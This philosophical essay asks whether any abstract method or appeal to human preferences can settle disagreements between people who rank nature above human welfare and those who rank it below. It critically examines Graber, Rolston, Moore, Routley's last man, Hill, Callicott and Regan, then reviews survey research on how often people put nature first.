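# Is There an Abstract Way to Determine the Right Outcome, and Can Human Preferences Settle It?

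## The question, the example and the terms needed to follow them

Some people rank the flourishing of nature above human welfare when the two conflict. David Graber, a research biologist with the United States National Park Service, took this view in *Mother Nature as a Hothouse Flower* (1989), a newspaper review of Bill McKibben's book on global warming, *The End of Nature*. He wrote that human happiness matters less than "a wild and healthy planet", and that a species or a free-flowing river had more value to him than another human body, "or a billion of them".

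Other people hold the reverse, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether either side is making a mistake. That dispute belongs partly to ethics, the study of what is good and how to act, and partly to metaethics, the study of whether moral claims state facts and how anyone could know that they do. The disagreement between a planet-first person (someone with Graber's ordering) and a humans-first person (someone with the opposite ordering) is a useful test case for both fields because it looks so hard to resolve.

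### The argument

An outcome, in what follows, is a whole way the world could turn out, as opposed to a single act or policy. An abstract method is a procedure or principle that ranks outcomes without relying on the values of any particular person or group. Some people take the planet-first person as proof that no such method works, and that asking what humans want will not work either. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

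1. People rank outcomes incompatibly, and they can go on doing so when they agree about all the ordinary facts.
2. Neither reason nor any fact privileges one of these rankings over the others.
3. An abstract method could pick out the right outcome only if reason or fact did privilege a ranking.
4. So no abstract method picks out the right outcome.
5. Human preferences could stand in for such a method only if they agreed, or if something privileged one way of choosing among them when they did not.
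6. They do not agree (by 1), and nothing privileges one way of choosing among them (by 2).
7. So human preferences cannot stand in for an abstract method.

The argument has no single author, but parts of it are easy to find. Russell (1961), in *Science and Ethics*, contrasted Jeremy Bentham, who thought one man's pleasure as important as another's, with Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that only the great man mattered on his own account. Russell could find no scientific or intellectual way to show either of them that the other was right. *The absence of objective morality* (2021), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, makes the same point for a general audience. One person says that killing animals for meat is wrong because they feel pain, another replies that eating them gives him great pleasure, and nobody has an objective scale for comparing the pain with the pleasure. The post concludes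 that morality rests on preference. Steps 5 to 7 challenge that conclusion, because the preferences themselves conflict.

Graber's existence supports only premise 1. It shows that someone holds the ranking, not that the ranking is as good as any other, so premise 2 needs separate support. Premise 2 also covers only rankings of outcomes, but step 6 applies it to ways of settling disputes between rankings. A person could think that no ranking has special standing and still think that some ways of settling the dispute are fairer than others.

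### How far the planet-first person has to go

"Putting the planet first" covers at least four attitudes, and only one of them suits the argument:

1. *Nature for our sake.* Forests and rivers matter because people depend on them.
2. *Nature alongside us.* Natural things have intrinsic value, meaning value for their own sake, and human beings have it too.
3. *Nature first.* When the two conflict, nature takes priority.
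4. *Nature without us.* Human extinction is acceptable, or welcome, if nature recovers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* introduces its subject with the choice between the first two attitudes, which is whether wrecking the environment is wrong only because human well-being depends on it or also because natural things have value in their own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* notes that a duty to protect the environment for human sake might be owed to people living now or to people not yet born. Either way, someone who values nature for our sake has the same ultimate aim as a humans-first person. If they disagree about a dam, they disagree about how it will affect people, and better information could in principle settle the matter.

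Valuing nature alongside people adds a second ultimate aim but doesn't settle which aim takes priority when the two conflict. Two people who both value tigers and villagers may agree about every real case. The conflict in the argument arises only when one of them says that the villagers should lose.

Holmes Rolston, an American environmental philosopher, did take this position about an actual place. Royal Chitwan National Park, in lowland Nepal, is a main refuge for Bengal tigers and Asian rhinoceroses, which survived there because malaria kept settlers away until a campaign against mosquitoes in the mid-twentieth century. *Saving Nature, Feeding People, and the Foundations of Ethics* (Rolston, 1998) gives the region's population as 36,000 in 1950 and 8.6 million in 1991, half of them desperately poor. The army stops them from grazing cattle or cutting timber in the park. Rolston approved: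 "I put the tigers first". He argued that hunger was not a sufficient reason to sacrifice the park, because ploughing it up would leave the social causes of hunger in place. He also showed concern for the people living nearby by sending $5,000 to a local hospital. His earlier article, *Feeding people versus saving nature?*, adds that people already value many worthwhile things above feeding the hungry, which is awkward for his critics.

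Rolston quotes the opposite ranking from a World Health Organization commission. In 1992, the commission made human survival a first-order principle and respect for nature a second-order principle, which applies only when it does not conflict with the first. Rolston comments that this ranking is humane and that it also means there will be no tigers or rhinos.

In *Saving Nature, Feeding People and Ethics*, Attfield (1998) replied to Rolston by disputing the conflict rather than the ranking. He argued that authentic development, being socially and ecologically sustainable, will seldom clash with saving nature. He may be right, in which case the disagreement matters less in practice, but it still exists. Premise 1 requires only that people would rank the outcomes differently if they had to choose, and Attfield's "seldom" implies that they sometimes do have to choose.

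The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement goes further and asks people to stop having children, so that humanity dies out peacefully and the biosphere recovers. Its first newsletter, *These EXIT Times* (1991), calls this a moral choice that every human would have to make. Graber is better read as an extreme case of putting nature first than as a supporter of extinction. He ended his review hoping for "the right virus" to come along, but only until *Homo sapiens* should "decide to rejoin nature", which suggests a future with people in it.

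The argument needs only a view that puts nature before humans. Adding extinction makes the example more vivid, but also easy to dismiss as an oddity. Putting nature first is fairly common, at least in what people tell researchers. In the multinational surveys behind *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, at least a quarter of respondents reported valuing nature over humans.

### Three outcomes

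Chitwan is one park, and the argument is about whole outcomes, so it helps to have a simplified set:

- **H** maximizes human welfare and loses most wild nature.
- **P** restores wild nature at great human cost, though humanity survives.
- **M** is a compromise, with more wild nature than H and less human hardship than P.

The symbol "≻" means "ranks above". The planet-first person's ranking is P ≻ M ≻ H, and the humans-first person's is H ≻ M ≻ P. If both know exactly what each outcome would contain, neither can attribute the disagreement to the other's ignorance.

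M is second on both lists. Choosing it for that reason relies on the principle "choose what nobody ranks last", which itself needs a defense. A third person might rank M last, seeing it as a world with the poverty of P and the tameness of H.

The pattern is realistic. Half Earth is a proposal to set aside half of the planet for nature. According to 360info, it would disrupt a billion human lives, but failing to protect most of the Earth's biodiversity would also do harm.

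### Preference and welfare

"Let human beings settle it" could mean judging outcomes by people's welfare or by their preferences. A person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another, whether or not the person who has it stands to gain. The two can favor different outcomes among H, M and P. Suppose a planet-first person prefers P, although she would be poorer and sicker there than in H. Her welfare is higher in H, but she need not be confused about her own interests. She has what philosophers call an external preference, one about things other than her own life.

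If everybody became a planet-first person, a method that satisfied human preferences would select P, while one that maximized human welfare would still select H. So a humans-first person cannot appeal to what people want as if it were the same as what is good for them.

Russell made the same distinction with an imaginary legislator who is scrupulously disinterested. The legislator ignores desires that concern only his own welfare, so he never writes a law to enrich himself. But he still has desires that seem to him impersonal. In Russell's examples, he may want an ordered hierarchy from king to peasant, or want women to be submissive to men. A wish for a wild planet is also impersonal in this sense. An impersonal preference isn't selfish, but that doesn't make it wise or give it authority over people who don't share it.

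Welfare always belongs to someone, though not necessarily to a human being. In *Soundbite*, a later interview for the magazine *Reason*, Lynch asked Graber whether AIDS was the virus he had hoped for. Graber answered that anything that reduced human numbers would benefit almost every other living thing, and that whether it was desirable for human beings was "a completely different issue". Both parts of his answer are about what is good *for* somebody or something, and a humans-first person could accept them both. She and Graber disagree about which outcome is better overall, and a list of winners and losers can't settle that without some view about how much each of them counts.

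### No fact, no way to find it, no way to persuade

Premise 2 is ambiguous. People who defend it often run together three claims:

- *No fact.* There is no fact about which outcome is right.
- *No procedure.* There is such a fact, but no procedure for finding it.
- *No universal persuasion.* No procedure would persuade everyone, even if somebody had found the answer.

A question can have a right answer even if there is no procedure for finding it. Some definite number of tigers lived in the forests that are now Chitwan on the first day of 1900, though presumably nobody counted them and no surviving evidence would let anyone recover the figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that if moral facts do not depend on anyone's thinking, everyone could get them wrong, so the hope that morality is objective is in tension with the hope of guaranteed access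 to it.

Failing to persuade someone of a claim does not show that there is no fact about it. A man determined to believe that the Earth is six thousand years old can reject any amount of geological evidence, but the Earth is still far older than that. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, made this point against the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had held that people can argue about morality only if they already share some values. Railton granted Ayer an instrumental picture of reason, on which people can reason about how to reach their ends but not about which ends to have. He replied that, on that picture, people have reason to form beliefs well only so far as doing so serves their ends. A person with unusual ends could therefore refuse to accept even the results of empirical science without being irrational, however strong the evidence. If this does not show that there are no scientific facts,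 the parallel point about morality does not show that there are no moral facts. The reply establishes only that science and morality are alike in this respect, and gives no positive reason to believe in moral facts.

Russell moved from one claim to the other in a single sentence, arguing that because no way of deciding a difference about values "can be even imagined", the difference must be one of taste. This goes further than the tiger case, where anyone can imagine a census in 1900. But his conclusion also requires the premise that a question has no right answer if no conceivable evidence could settle it, which is a contested thesis about truth in general. Russell's point is more convincing as a possible explanation of why disputes about value never seem to end than as a proof that they have no answer.

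Agreement also does not guarantee truth. If every planet-first person changed sides, that would not by itself make H the right outcome. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares this to bombs, which people cannot make safe by agreeing that they are safe.

The difference matters for step 4. If there is no fact about the right outcome, no method can identify it. If there is a fact but no procedure for finding it, nobody has a usable method, though Graber or his opponent may still be plainly wrong. If the only thing missing is a method that persuades everyone, step 4 does not follow, because a sound method might exist without persuading Graber.

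### The positions

Philosophers sort themselves by what they make of a sentence such as "P is better than H".

A moral realist thinks that sentences of this kind are meant to report facts and that some of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as the common core of realism and notes that some accounts also require the facts to be independent of human thought and practice. "Realism" here includes that requirement. If the sentence is true, it is true whatever anyone wants, and the humans-first person is mistaken. A realist does not have to claim to know which side is right. Railton, for example, holds that moral properties are objective and that nobody can say in advance how many moral questions have determinable answers.

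Anti-realism is the family of views on which realism is false, and error theory is one of them. An error theorist agrees with the realist that "P is better than H" is meant to state a fact, but thinks there are no facts of that kind. An atheist takes a similar view of statements describing God. On the error theorist's view, "P is better than H" and "H is better than P" are both untrue.

An expressivist thinks the sentence expresses an attitude, which is neither true nor false, rather than reporting a fact. In Russell's version, "this is good in itself" means "Would that everybody desired this." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* gives non-cognitivism and emotivism as other names for his view.

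A relativist thinks the sentence can be true, but only relative to the standards of some person or group. It might be true when Graber says it and false when his opponent does. Writers usually count relativists as anti-realists, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a relativist can also be a realist. For example, a person could believe that different duties bind different castes, and that this is an objective fact about the universe. The relativists relevant here think the standards come from people's own views.

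A constructivist thinks a moral sentence is true because people would endorse it from a suitably specified point of view, such as that of fully rational agents or impartial spectators. Most constructivists count as anti-realists on the definition used here, since they think moral truth depends on a standpoint built out of commitments people already have. Some philosophers, however, regard certain versions of constructivism as realist.

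Planet-first people do not all belong in one of these camps. Rolston wrote that he would not make such efforts for tigers if he thought their value was only what one culture or another chose to assign to them. That is a realist's reason, and it commits him to rejecting premise 2, so he would call the argument unsound even though he provides one of its best examples. Graber also claimed that nature has intrinsic value, but he qualified with "to me" his claim that it outweighs a billion people. Whether environmentalists have anything to lose here is disputed. *Should Environmental Ethicists Fear Moral Anti-Realism?* (Schwenkenbecher and Rubin, 2019) discusses the worry that widespread anti-realism would undermine what environmental ethicists are trying to do. Russell thought that belief in objective values gave nobody an advantage in a fundamental quarrel, because the only way to change an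 opponent's actions is to change his desires.

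## Thought experiments about nature without people

A humans-first person could try to end the dispute by arguing that the planet-first person is confused. Nature gives people food, medicine, beauty and solitude, and someone who loves forests may not have noticed how many of her reasons depend on these benefits. If so, she will find nothing left to value once she sets them aside, and premise 1 will lose its best example. Philosophers test this by imagining nature without people.

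The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that, apart from qualities of human beings, he could find nothing good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". People call landscapes good because they are beautiful, but he thought it obvious that nobody would consider it rational to try to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever look at it.

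### Moore's two worlds

G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, replied in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that he did consider it rational to produce beauty even if nobody could ever see it. He asked readers to imagine a world as beautiful as they could make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest possible world, a heap of filth with no redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived or could live in either world, so nobody enjoys the beauty or suffers from the filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would do well to produce it rather than the ugly one if we could.

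This thought experiment applies what Moore called the method of isolation, in which we judge whether something has intrinsic value by considering whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone. A river in an otherwise empty world waters nobody's fields, so any value it has there cannot come from its usefulness.

Moore's verdict is too weak to support the planet-first person's view. He granted that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. Later in the same book, he added that the mere existence of beauty had some value, but a negligible amount compared with being conscious of beauty. By that weighting, a modest amount of human enjoyment would outweigh a great deal of unseen wilderness.

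Moore then gave up even that view, as Lamb (2018) shows in *The Last Man*. By 1912, he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942, he held that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having an experience. This is awkward for anyone who treats his two worlds as a proof, because Moore himself came to agree with Sidgwick. But it doesn't show that his earlier verdict was confused, since he seems to have understood both positions well enough to hold each of them in turn.

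### The last man

Seventy years after *Principia Ethica*, Richard Routley, a philosopher working in Australia who later changed his name to Sylvan, devised a similar case. Lamb found no sign that Routley ever mentioned Moore's version. In *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?* (1973), Routley attacked a principle he considered central to Western ethics. This "freedom principle" holds that people should be able to do as they wish, as long as they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably.

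Routley's counterexample is a man who has survived the collapse of the world system and knows that he is the last person alive. He sets out to kill every animal and plant he can. We can suppose he does it painlessly. There is nobody else to harm and he does not harm himself, so the freedom principle permits the killing, but Routley thought it was plainly wrong.

A reader might condemn the last man only because he seems to be acting out of spite, so Routley added the *last people*. They are numerous, and they know that radiation has made reproduction impossible. They humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and replace the remaining forests with quarries or plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, seeking salvation, or keeping everyone too busy to brood on the coming extinction. Routley thought they still behaved badly. J. Baird Callicott,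 an American environmental philosopher, retold the story in 1979 with the last people acting out of bitterness. Lamb points out that this defeats the purpose of the variant, which was to remove bad motives.

Another reader might object to the destruction only because it kills animals. In 1980, Richard and Val Routley proposed versions of the thought experiment in which the wilderness contains plants but no sentient creatures. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings matter has to say that destroying this wilderness is permissible.

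Lamb reduces the 1973 argument to three lines:

1. If the freedom principle is true, the last man's conduct is permissible.
2. His conduct is not permissible.
3. So the freedom principle is false.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is purely negative. Lamb shows that the paper of 1973 contains no appeal to intrinsic value at all. Val Routley raised the idea in print in 1975, other philosophers connected it with the last man, and the Routleys adopted it together in 1980. The argument that environmental philosophers now associate with the last man is longer:

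1. The last man acts wrongly.
2. He harms no human being, and nothing he destroys could have been of use to one.
3. The best explanation of why he acts wrongly is that the things he destroys have value for their own sake.
4. So some natural things have intrinsic value.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because an inference to the best explanation is only as strong as that explanation's advantage over the alternatives. Routley himself had tentatively suggested one alternative, that an act can be wrong because it would harm people *if* they were placed in the environment, even though nobody will be. Robert Elliot suggested another in 1978. If value lies in satisfying desires, whether or not anyone lives to feel satisfied, then Routley's desire in 1978 that stands of mountain ash should still exist in 2078 is itself a reason to keep them. Lamb replies that this makes the verdict depend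 on what people happen to want. The last man wants everything dead, and destroying it satisfies that desire.

*The last man argument revisited* (Peterson and Sandin, 2013) criticizes the argument, and Altshuler's *The Value of Nonhuman Nature* collects several objections to it. One is that our reaction to the last man might be a psychological fact about us, with no bearing on what is right. Another is that the wrong might be aesthetic. Many people would object if the last man defaced Picasso's *Guernica*. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, imagined a similar case in which all humanity was doomed to die next Christmas Day. He thought that anyone who cared about art would regret the destruction of great works at the same moment. But if killing off the whales is wrong in the same way as defacing *Guernica*, then either paintings have moral standing or whales have no more standing than paintings.

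Altshuler's remaining objection is harder to answer. Removing future generations from a story does not remove them from the reader's mind. A reader who has spent her life among people who need forests may still react as if somebody will need this one.

If the last man resembles us and acts in a world like ours, our verdict may reflect ordinary human concerns about how people should behave. One could try to avoid this by moving the case further from ordinary life, but if nothing human remains, as in Moore's worlds, it becomes doubtful what "better" means, since nobody exists for whom anything could be better or worse.

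The second half of this dilemma is less threatening than it looks, because a person can judge a world that she isn't in. Lamb separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a world with no valuers in it contains nothing of value. Anyone who condemns the last man for the state in which he leaves the Earth must reject this claim, because she thinks the wreckage is worse than what he could have left, even though nobody will be there to mind. The second is that things have value only if some actual valuer, at some time, values them. She can still accept this claim, because Routley and his readers are actual valuers and they are judging the Earth that the last man leaves.

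So a planet-first person can accept the whole argument, including that nature has intrinsic value, and still be an anti-realist. The Routleys themselves held that value judgments are true or false only relative to a system of valuation, and Richard later wrote that no such system is uniquely correct. Premise 2, that no fact or reason privileges one ranking over the others, is therefore compatible with the best-known argument for nature's intrinsic value.

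### Explaining the verdict by looking at people

According to two other alternatives to step 3, something is wrong with the last man, but the problem lies in human beings rather than in the things he destroys.

*Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments* (Hill, 1983) begins with a wealthy eccentric who bought a house surrounded by flowers and shaded by a huge old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill asks "What sort of person would do a thing like that?" rather than whether the man violated anybody's rights. He compares the man to a grandson who waits for his inheritance with mock devotion and then secretly spits on his grandmother's grave. The spitting may hurt nobody and violate no right, but we still think badly of the grandson.

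Hill suggests that indifference to nature is usually a sign that a person lacks traits from which virtues grow. Humility requires being able to see things as important apart from their effect on oneself and one's group. Self-acceptance involves acknowledging that one is a natural creature that grows and dies like others. Gratitude grows partly from the common tendency to cherish what gives us joy. Hill imagines a critic who spends his vacations hiking in the Sierras but thinks that if all sentient beings were to die tomorrow, we might as well blow up the plants too. Hill answers that a person who really took joy in the redwoods would normally come to want them to survive, much as people come to care about mementos for their own sake.

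He acknowledges that indifference to nature is not itself a vice, that there may be exceptions to the pattern, and that he has not shown the destructive acts to be wrong. His account fits some of Routley's cases better than others. It explains our dislike of a man who kills everything he can reach, but the last people may be humble and grateful and still need the farmland, so anyone who condemns them too needs a further reason.

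Rolston, who put the tigers of Chitwan ahead of hungry villagers, thinks that accounts like Hill's get the order wrong. As Altshuler reports his view, we recognize the value of natural things but add nothing to it, and an account of the virtues should start from that value. A defender of Hill can reply that Rolston has assumed what the last man thought experiment was supposed to prove. Either way, Hill's account doesn't show that the planet-first person is confused, because Hill treats caring about a forest for its own sake as a normal and healthy human attitude.

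Altshuler's own explanation is more indirect. He assumes that we have obligations only to human beings, but argues that we should still *experience* nature as making claims on us. People see pain in other mammals and purposes in animals and even plants, and they tend to respond to similar features in similar ways. Someone who trains himself to ignore need in one kind of creature has already weakened the response he relies on to treat people well, in addition to risking callousness toward them later. So anyone with duties to people has an indirect duty to see value in nature, whether or not that value exists.

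Altshuler cites experiments by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson as evidence. People who read editorials stressing how similar animals are to humans became more inclined to humanize immigrants and empathize with them. Material that compared humans to animals, rather than animals to humans, had no similar effect. Altshuler warns that only one laboratory had done this work, and only on Canadians. The experiments also concern attitudes to animals, so they offer little direct support for his claims about trees and swamps.

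Altshuler's account is also hard to apply to Routley's case, because the indirect duty exists to help us meet our obligations to other people, and the last man has no other people left. Altshuler can explain why the rest of us do well to recoil from the last man, but he has more trouble explaining why the last man himself should stop.

### When somebody has to lose

Even if the last man acts wrongly because living things have intrinsic value, the planet-first person must still defend most of her view, because his case includes no villagers whose interests compete with nature's. The case of the last people comes closer, since they get some use from what they destroy. But they are only one generation, and whatever they gain ends with them.

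Intrinsic value has no fixed weight. Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, points out that almost everyone already accepts that at least human beings have intrinsic value. If one thing is useful for getting a second, and the second for getting a third, the chain has to end in something worth having for itself. Environmental philosophers claim that more things have this same kind of value. The regress argument does not show which things have intrinsic value, so it cannot decide between Graber and someone who thinks the chain always ends in people.

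Some conservationists have claimed that nature's intrinsic value is infinite. Hyde rejects this, because infinite values make choice impossible. If one human life had infinite value, a hundred lives would be worth no more, so there would be no reason to save the hundred rather than the one. He also rejects the idea that everything with intrinsic value has it equally.

If values are finite and unequal, some natural things might outweigh some human interests. The Routleys embraced this result and proposed weighing human welfare together with factors such as the diversity, naturalness and stability of natural systems. They argued that letting human beings win every serious conflict would give nature very little weight, or none, exactly where its weight matters. They were right about this, but a humans-first person can agree with them. She may think that forests matter for their own sake but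 matter less than people do. A list of factors won't change her mind, because she disagrees with the planet-first person about the weights.

To test the relative weights of nature and human interests, we need cases in which protecting nature harms people. Chitwan is one, but Rolston's defense of the park rested partly on the claim that ploughing it up would leave the causes of hunger in place. To separate his values from his view of the facts, we can suppose that ploughing the park would permanently end hunger in the region. A defender of the park who would still keep the tigers puts nature first in the sense the argument requires. Otherwise, their defense relied on a prediction about poverty.

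In *Respect for Nature* (1986), the American philosopher Paul Taylor considered the most extreme case, the complete disappearance of human beings. He wrote that the rest of the Earth's community of life would carry on and would probably be better off, and that someone speaking for its interests would most likely greet the end of the human era with "Good riddance!" Unlike the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, Taylor did not conclude that people ought to die out. He thought that every organism has a good of its own and that all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth. Much of his book concerns how to settle conflicts fairly between humans and other living things. In his remark, he considered only who would benefit from our absence, which leaves open which outcome is better overall.

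Taylor was an *individualist*. He thought that only individual living things matter morally in their own right, and that a forest matters because of the organisms in it. A *holist* thinks that wholes such as species and ecosystems matter in their own right. Many holists follow the American forester Aldo Leopold, who wrote in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) that a thing is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it tends otherwise.

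If Leopold's sentence is all there is to ethics, the consequences for people are severe. Callicott accepted some of them in his 1980 essay *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair*. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for the difference in size, based on our place in the food chain.

Tom Regan, who defended the rights of individual animals, called this kind of holism "environmental fascism". In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he imagined a choice between killing a rare wildflower and killing a member of the plentiful human species. If the flower contributes more to the biotic community, such a holist has to say that killing the human would not be wrong. Regan thought this showed that holism is incompatible with individual rights.

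Callicott later replied that Leopold meant to add to our existing duties, not replace them. A person belongs to a family, a country and humanity as well as to a biotic community, and each brings its own obligations. When these conflict, Callicott gives priority to the closer and older communities, so the human being comes before the wildflower. But he adds that stronger interests can override weaker ones. On this basis, he argued that saving an ancient forest and its species could take priority over preserving loggers' jobs, since the loggers could find other work.

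This answers the charge of fascism but somewhat weakens the planet-first position. At Chitwan, the villagers belong to the closer community, and their interest in eating is among the strongest anyone can have. To put the species first, Callicott would have to show that its survival is a stronger interest. That depends on how much a species matters compared with people, which is what the two sides disagree about.

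Extinction is an awkward case for individualists. Regan held that belonging to an endangered species gives an animal no extra right to protection, so on his view the last tiger has the same claim on us as a member of a common species. Many people who care about extinction think something more than one animal is lost when the last tiger dies. Individualists can point to the harm extinction does to other animals or to people, but they can't count the loss of the species itself as a further harm.

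Regan's objection also applies more directly to acts than to outcomes. A planet-first person can believe that nobody may kill a human being to save a flower, or drive a family off its land to make room for tigers, and still think that P would be the better outcome. Her respect for rights limits what she may do to bring P about, but it doesn't change her ranking of H, M and P.

### The reader who does not share the verdict

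Regan's wildflower and Routley's last man both rely on the reader's verdict, and not every reader reaches the one the author wants. Altshuler mentions that many of his students don't think the last man does wrong in most versions of the story. Don Mannison, who described himself as "for the time being, a human chauvinist", raised this problem against the Routleys in a 1975 talk. He asked what they could tell a person, or a large group of people, who did not share their intuition. They could call such people morally immature, but their only evidence of immaturity would be the missing intuition. Mannison said they needed to show that one response was right, not that more people would give it in a survey. Hill made a similar complaint about Moore's test. Nature lovers will probably give one answer and people prone to destroy nature another, so intuition is "a poor arbiter" between them.

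Routley, by then called Sylvan, gave his fullest answer in 1986. He thought we learn about value through emotion, much as we learn about objects through perception, and that both sources are fallible. Drink, excitement or upbringing can distort a feeling, as when someone is terrified of harmless spiders but unmoved by the slaughter of dolphins. On his view, we should therefore ask whether a feeling lasts and survives reflection, and then use a wider theory of value to identify the reliable feelings.

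This is sensible advice for one person examining her own judgments, but it is less useful for a disagreement between two people. Graber and his opponent could both be sober, consistent and reflective, and still feel as they do. The theory that is supposed to sort their feelings is itself about what has value, so each of them will favor a different one. Sylvan thought that people could still judge some such theories better than others, but only "seen from where we are".

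Intuitions about cases limit what the person who has them can consistently believe. Someone who condemns the last people, knowing that they harm nobody and mean no harm, cannot also hold the freedom principle as Routley stated it. If she still wants the empty forest to stand after setting aside every human benefit, she also learns that her concern for it was never just concern for people. That is enough to show that the planet-first person is not confused. But a reader who feels nothing for the empty forest can be just as consistent, and the story gives her no reason to think that she has missed something.

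## Surveys and forced choices: how many people put nature first

Mannison told the Routleys that no survey could show whose response to the last man was right. A survey can still show how common the planet-first ranking is. This matters modestly to the argument, because if Graber were almost alone, critics could dismiss him as an eccentric or doubt that he meant what he wrote. Researchers have asked several hundred thousand people how they value nature and human beings. In some studies, more than a third of participants valued nature more. In another, people overwhelmingly preferred saving one human life to saving an entire species. Much of the difference between these results comes from the questions asked.

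### Ratings of moral worth

Psychologists call the set of beings a person cares about morally their "moral circle". One way to measure it is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate their moral concern for entities ranging from family members to human outgroups, animals and plants. The sum of the ratings gives the size of the circle, but two people with the same total can differ in whether they care more about foreigners or forests.

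One team of psychologists looked for this difference in three studies with 985 participants. They expected to find "tree-huggers", who attribute more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to people from marginalized or stigmatized groups, and "human-lovers", who do the opposite. Over a third of the participants valued nature above people from those groups. The tree-huggers had no more moral concern in total than the human-lovers, but they tended to attribute more mental capacity to animals and less to people from those groups.

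That last finding complicates premise 1, which concerns people who still rank outcomes differently when they agree about all the ordinary facts. How much a cow or a stranger can think and feel is partly a question of fact, so some tree-huggers might change their ratings if they learned more about it. Or people may attribute richer minds to creatures because they already care about them.

These findings came from limited American samples. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* extended them with data from 7,443 students in 42 samples and from 640,178 people in 86 nationally representative samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. At least 25% of people valued nature over humans, about 35% valued humans over nature, and up to 40% did neither. People in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance were more likely to put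 nature first, but national characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in the moral worth people attributed.

It is easy to read too much into the 25%, because a person can attribute slightly more worth to a rainforest than to a stranger while valuing both highly, and without ever having considered whether to let the stranger die for the rainforest. The same study found no consistent evidence that people who value nature do so at the expense of valuing humans. It found that putting nature first was associated with some bias against outgroups, but more closely with pro-environmental attitudes.

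The result also depends on which humans are on the list. The original Moral Expansiveness Scale included refugees, terrorists and national leaders, and someone can care more about a redwood than about a terrorist without ranking nature above humanity.

The format of the task also matters. Kyle Fiore Law, who led the multinational study, explained in a PsyPost article about other research that the best-known earlier tasks assumed concern expands outward step by step. Such tasks cannot easily detect someone who cares about whales but not about foreigners. Law's team used a measure that let people arrange their moral circles freely, so any trade-off could appear.

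Including nature in the moral circle is much more common than ranking it above people. Batavia, Bruskotter and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the ins and outs of biodiversity in the moral community*, asked 1,331 Americans how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements about people, animals, plants, species and ecosystems. One statement was that every person has value beyond being useful to others. Another was that people who cause an extinction have wronged the species itself. The researchers then sorted respondents by how much they included:

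| Group | What its members included | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrists | People only | 94 |
| Zoocentrists | People and animals | 112 |
| Biocentrists | People, animals and plants | 30 |
| Ecocentrists | All of these, plus species and ecosystems | 427 |

The other half of the sample fitted none of these patterns. Ecocentrists outnumbered anthropocentrists by more than four to one. They also agreed more strongly with the statement about every person's value, averaging 6.33 out of 7 against 5.84. Some of that gap may come from a general tendency to agree with statements. Respondents also had to agree with the two statements about people to enter any of the four groups, so a misanthrope could not have counted as an ecocentrist. The participants were paid members of an online panel and did not represent the country. Still, hundreds of them said that species and people both matter for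 their own sake.

People may not regard that as a moral view. The research page *Nature and Morality* summarizes a survey of 12,000 people in 12 countries about six reasons for valuing nature. Respondents were least likely to endorse the moral reasons. They were more likely to endorse nature's intrinsic value, which the survey treated as a separate reason.

### One life or a whole species

By long-held convention, firefighters try to save human life first, then property, then nature. *Social valuation of biodiversity relative to other types of assets at risk* (Woinarski, Garnett and Zander, 2024) tested whether the Australian public agrees with this order. In the survey, which used a method called best–worst scaling, respondents imagined a bushfire and repeatedly saw five assets from a list of eleven. Each time, they chose the one they most wanted to save and the one they least wanted to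 save.

The list included a person who had received no warning to evacuate and another who had ignored the warnings. It also included 50 koalas from a species with many other populations, one of only two populations of a wallaby species, and the only populations of a native snail and a native shrub, each of which would go extinct if its population burned. The remaining assets were a flock of sheep, farm buildings and equipment, a gallery of Indigenous rock art and a carved tree. An asset's score was the number of times a respondent chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst. Each asset appeared five times, so scores could range from +5 to −5.

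Woinarski, Zander and Garnett (2024) explain in *What would you do*, an article for general readers, that the 2,139 respondents overwhelmingly put the two people at the top. The person who had not been warned came first, but even the one who had ignored repeated advice ranked above every natural asset. The koalas came next, then the wallabies. Everything else had a negative score, with the house and shed at the bottom. A negative score means that respondents chose an asset as worst more often than as best, not that they thought it worthless.

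A conservation biologist would rank the natural assets in almost the opposite order from the respondents, because losing the snail or the shrub would be permanent and losing 50 koalas would not. Woinarski and colleagues suspect that images of koalas suffering in the 2019–20 fires influenced the answers. If so, many respondents were thinking about the pain of individual animals, which is different from Graber's concern for a wild planet.

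The bushfire result is compatible with the ratings, because the average score can be highest for the human being even if a quarter of respondents would rather save the snail. The bushfire question also involved an ordinary person facing a particular death, whereas the studies of tree-huggers measured the moral worth people assigned to stigmatized groups.

People may also judge the rescue differently from the outcome. Someone might think it would be wrong to leave a man to burn, whatever else was at stake, and still think the world loses more when a species disappears than when a man dies. One snail species is also much less than the planet, so a planet-first person less extreme than Graber might give up any number of snails to save a person and still refuse to give up most of the world's wild places.

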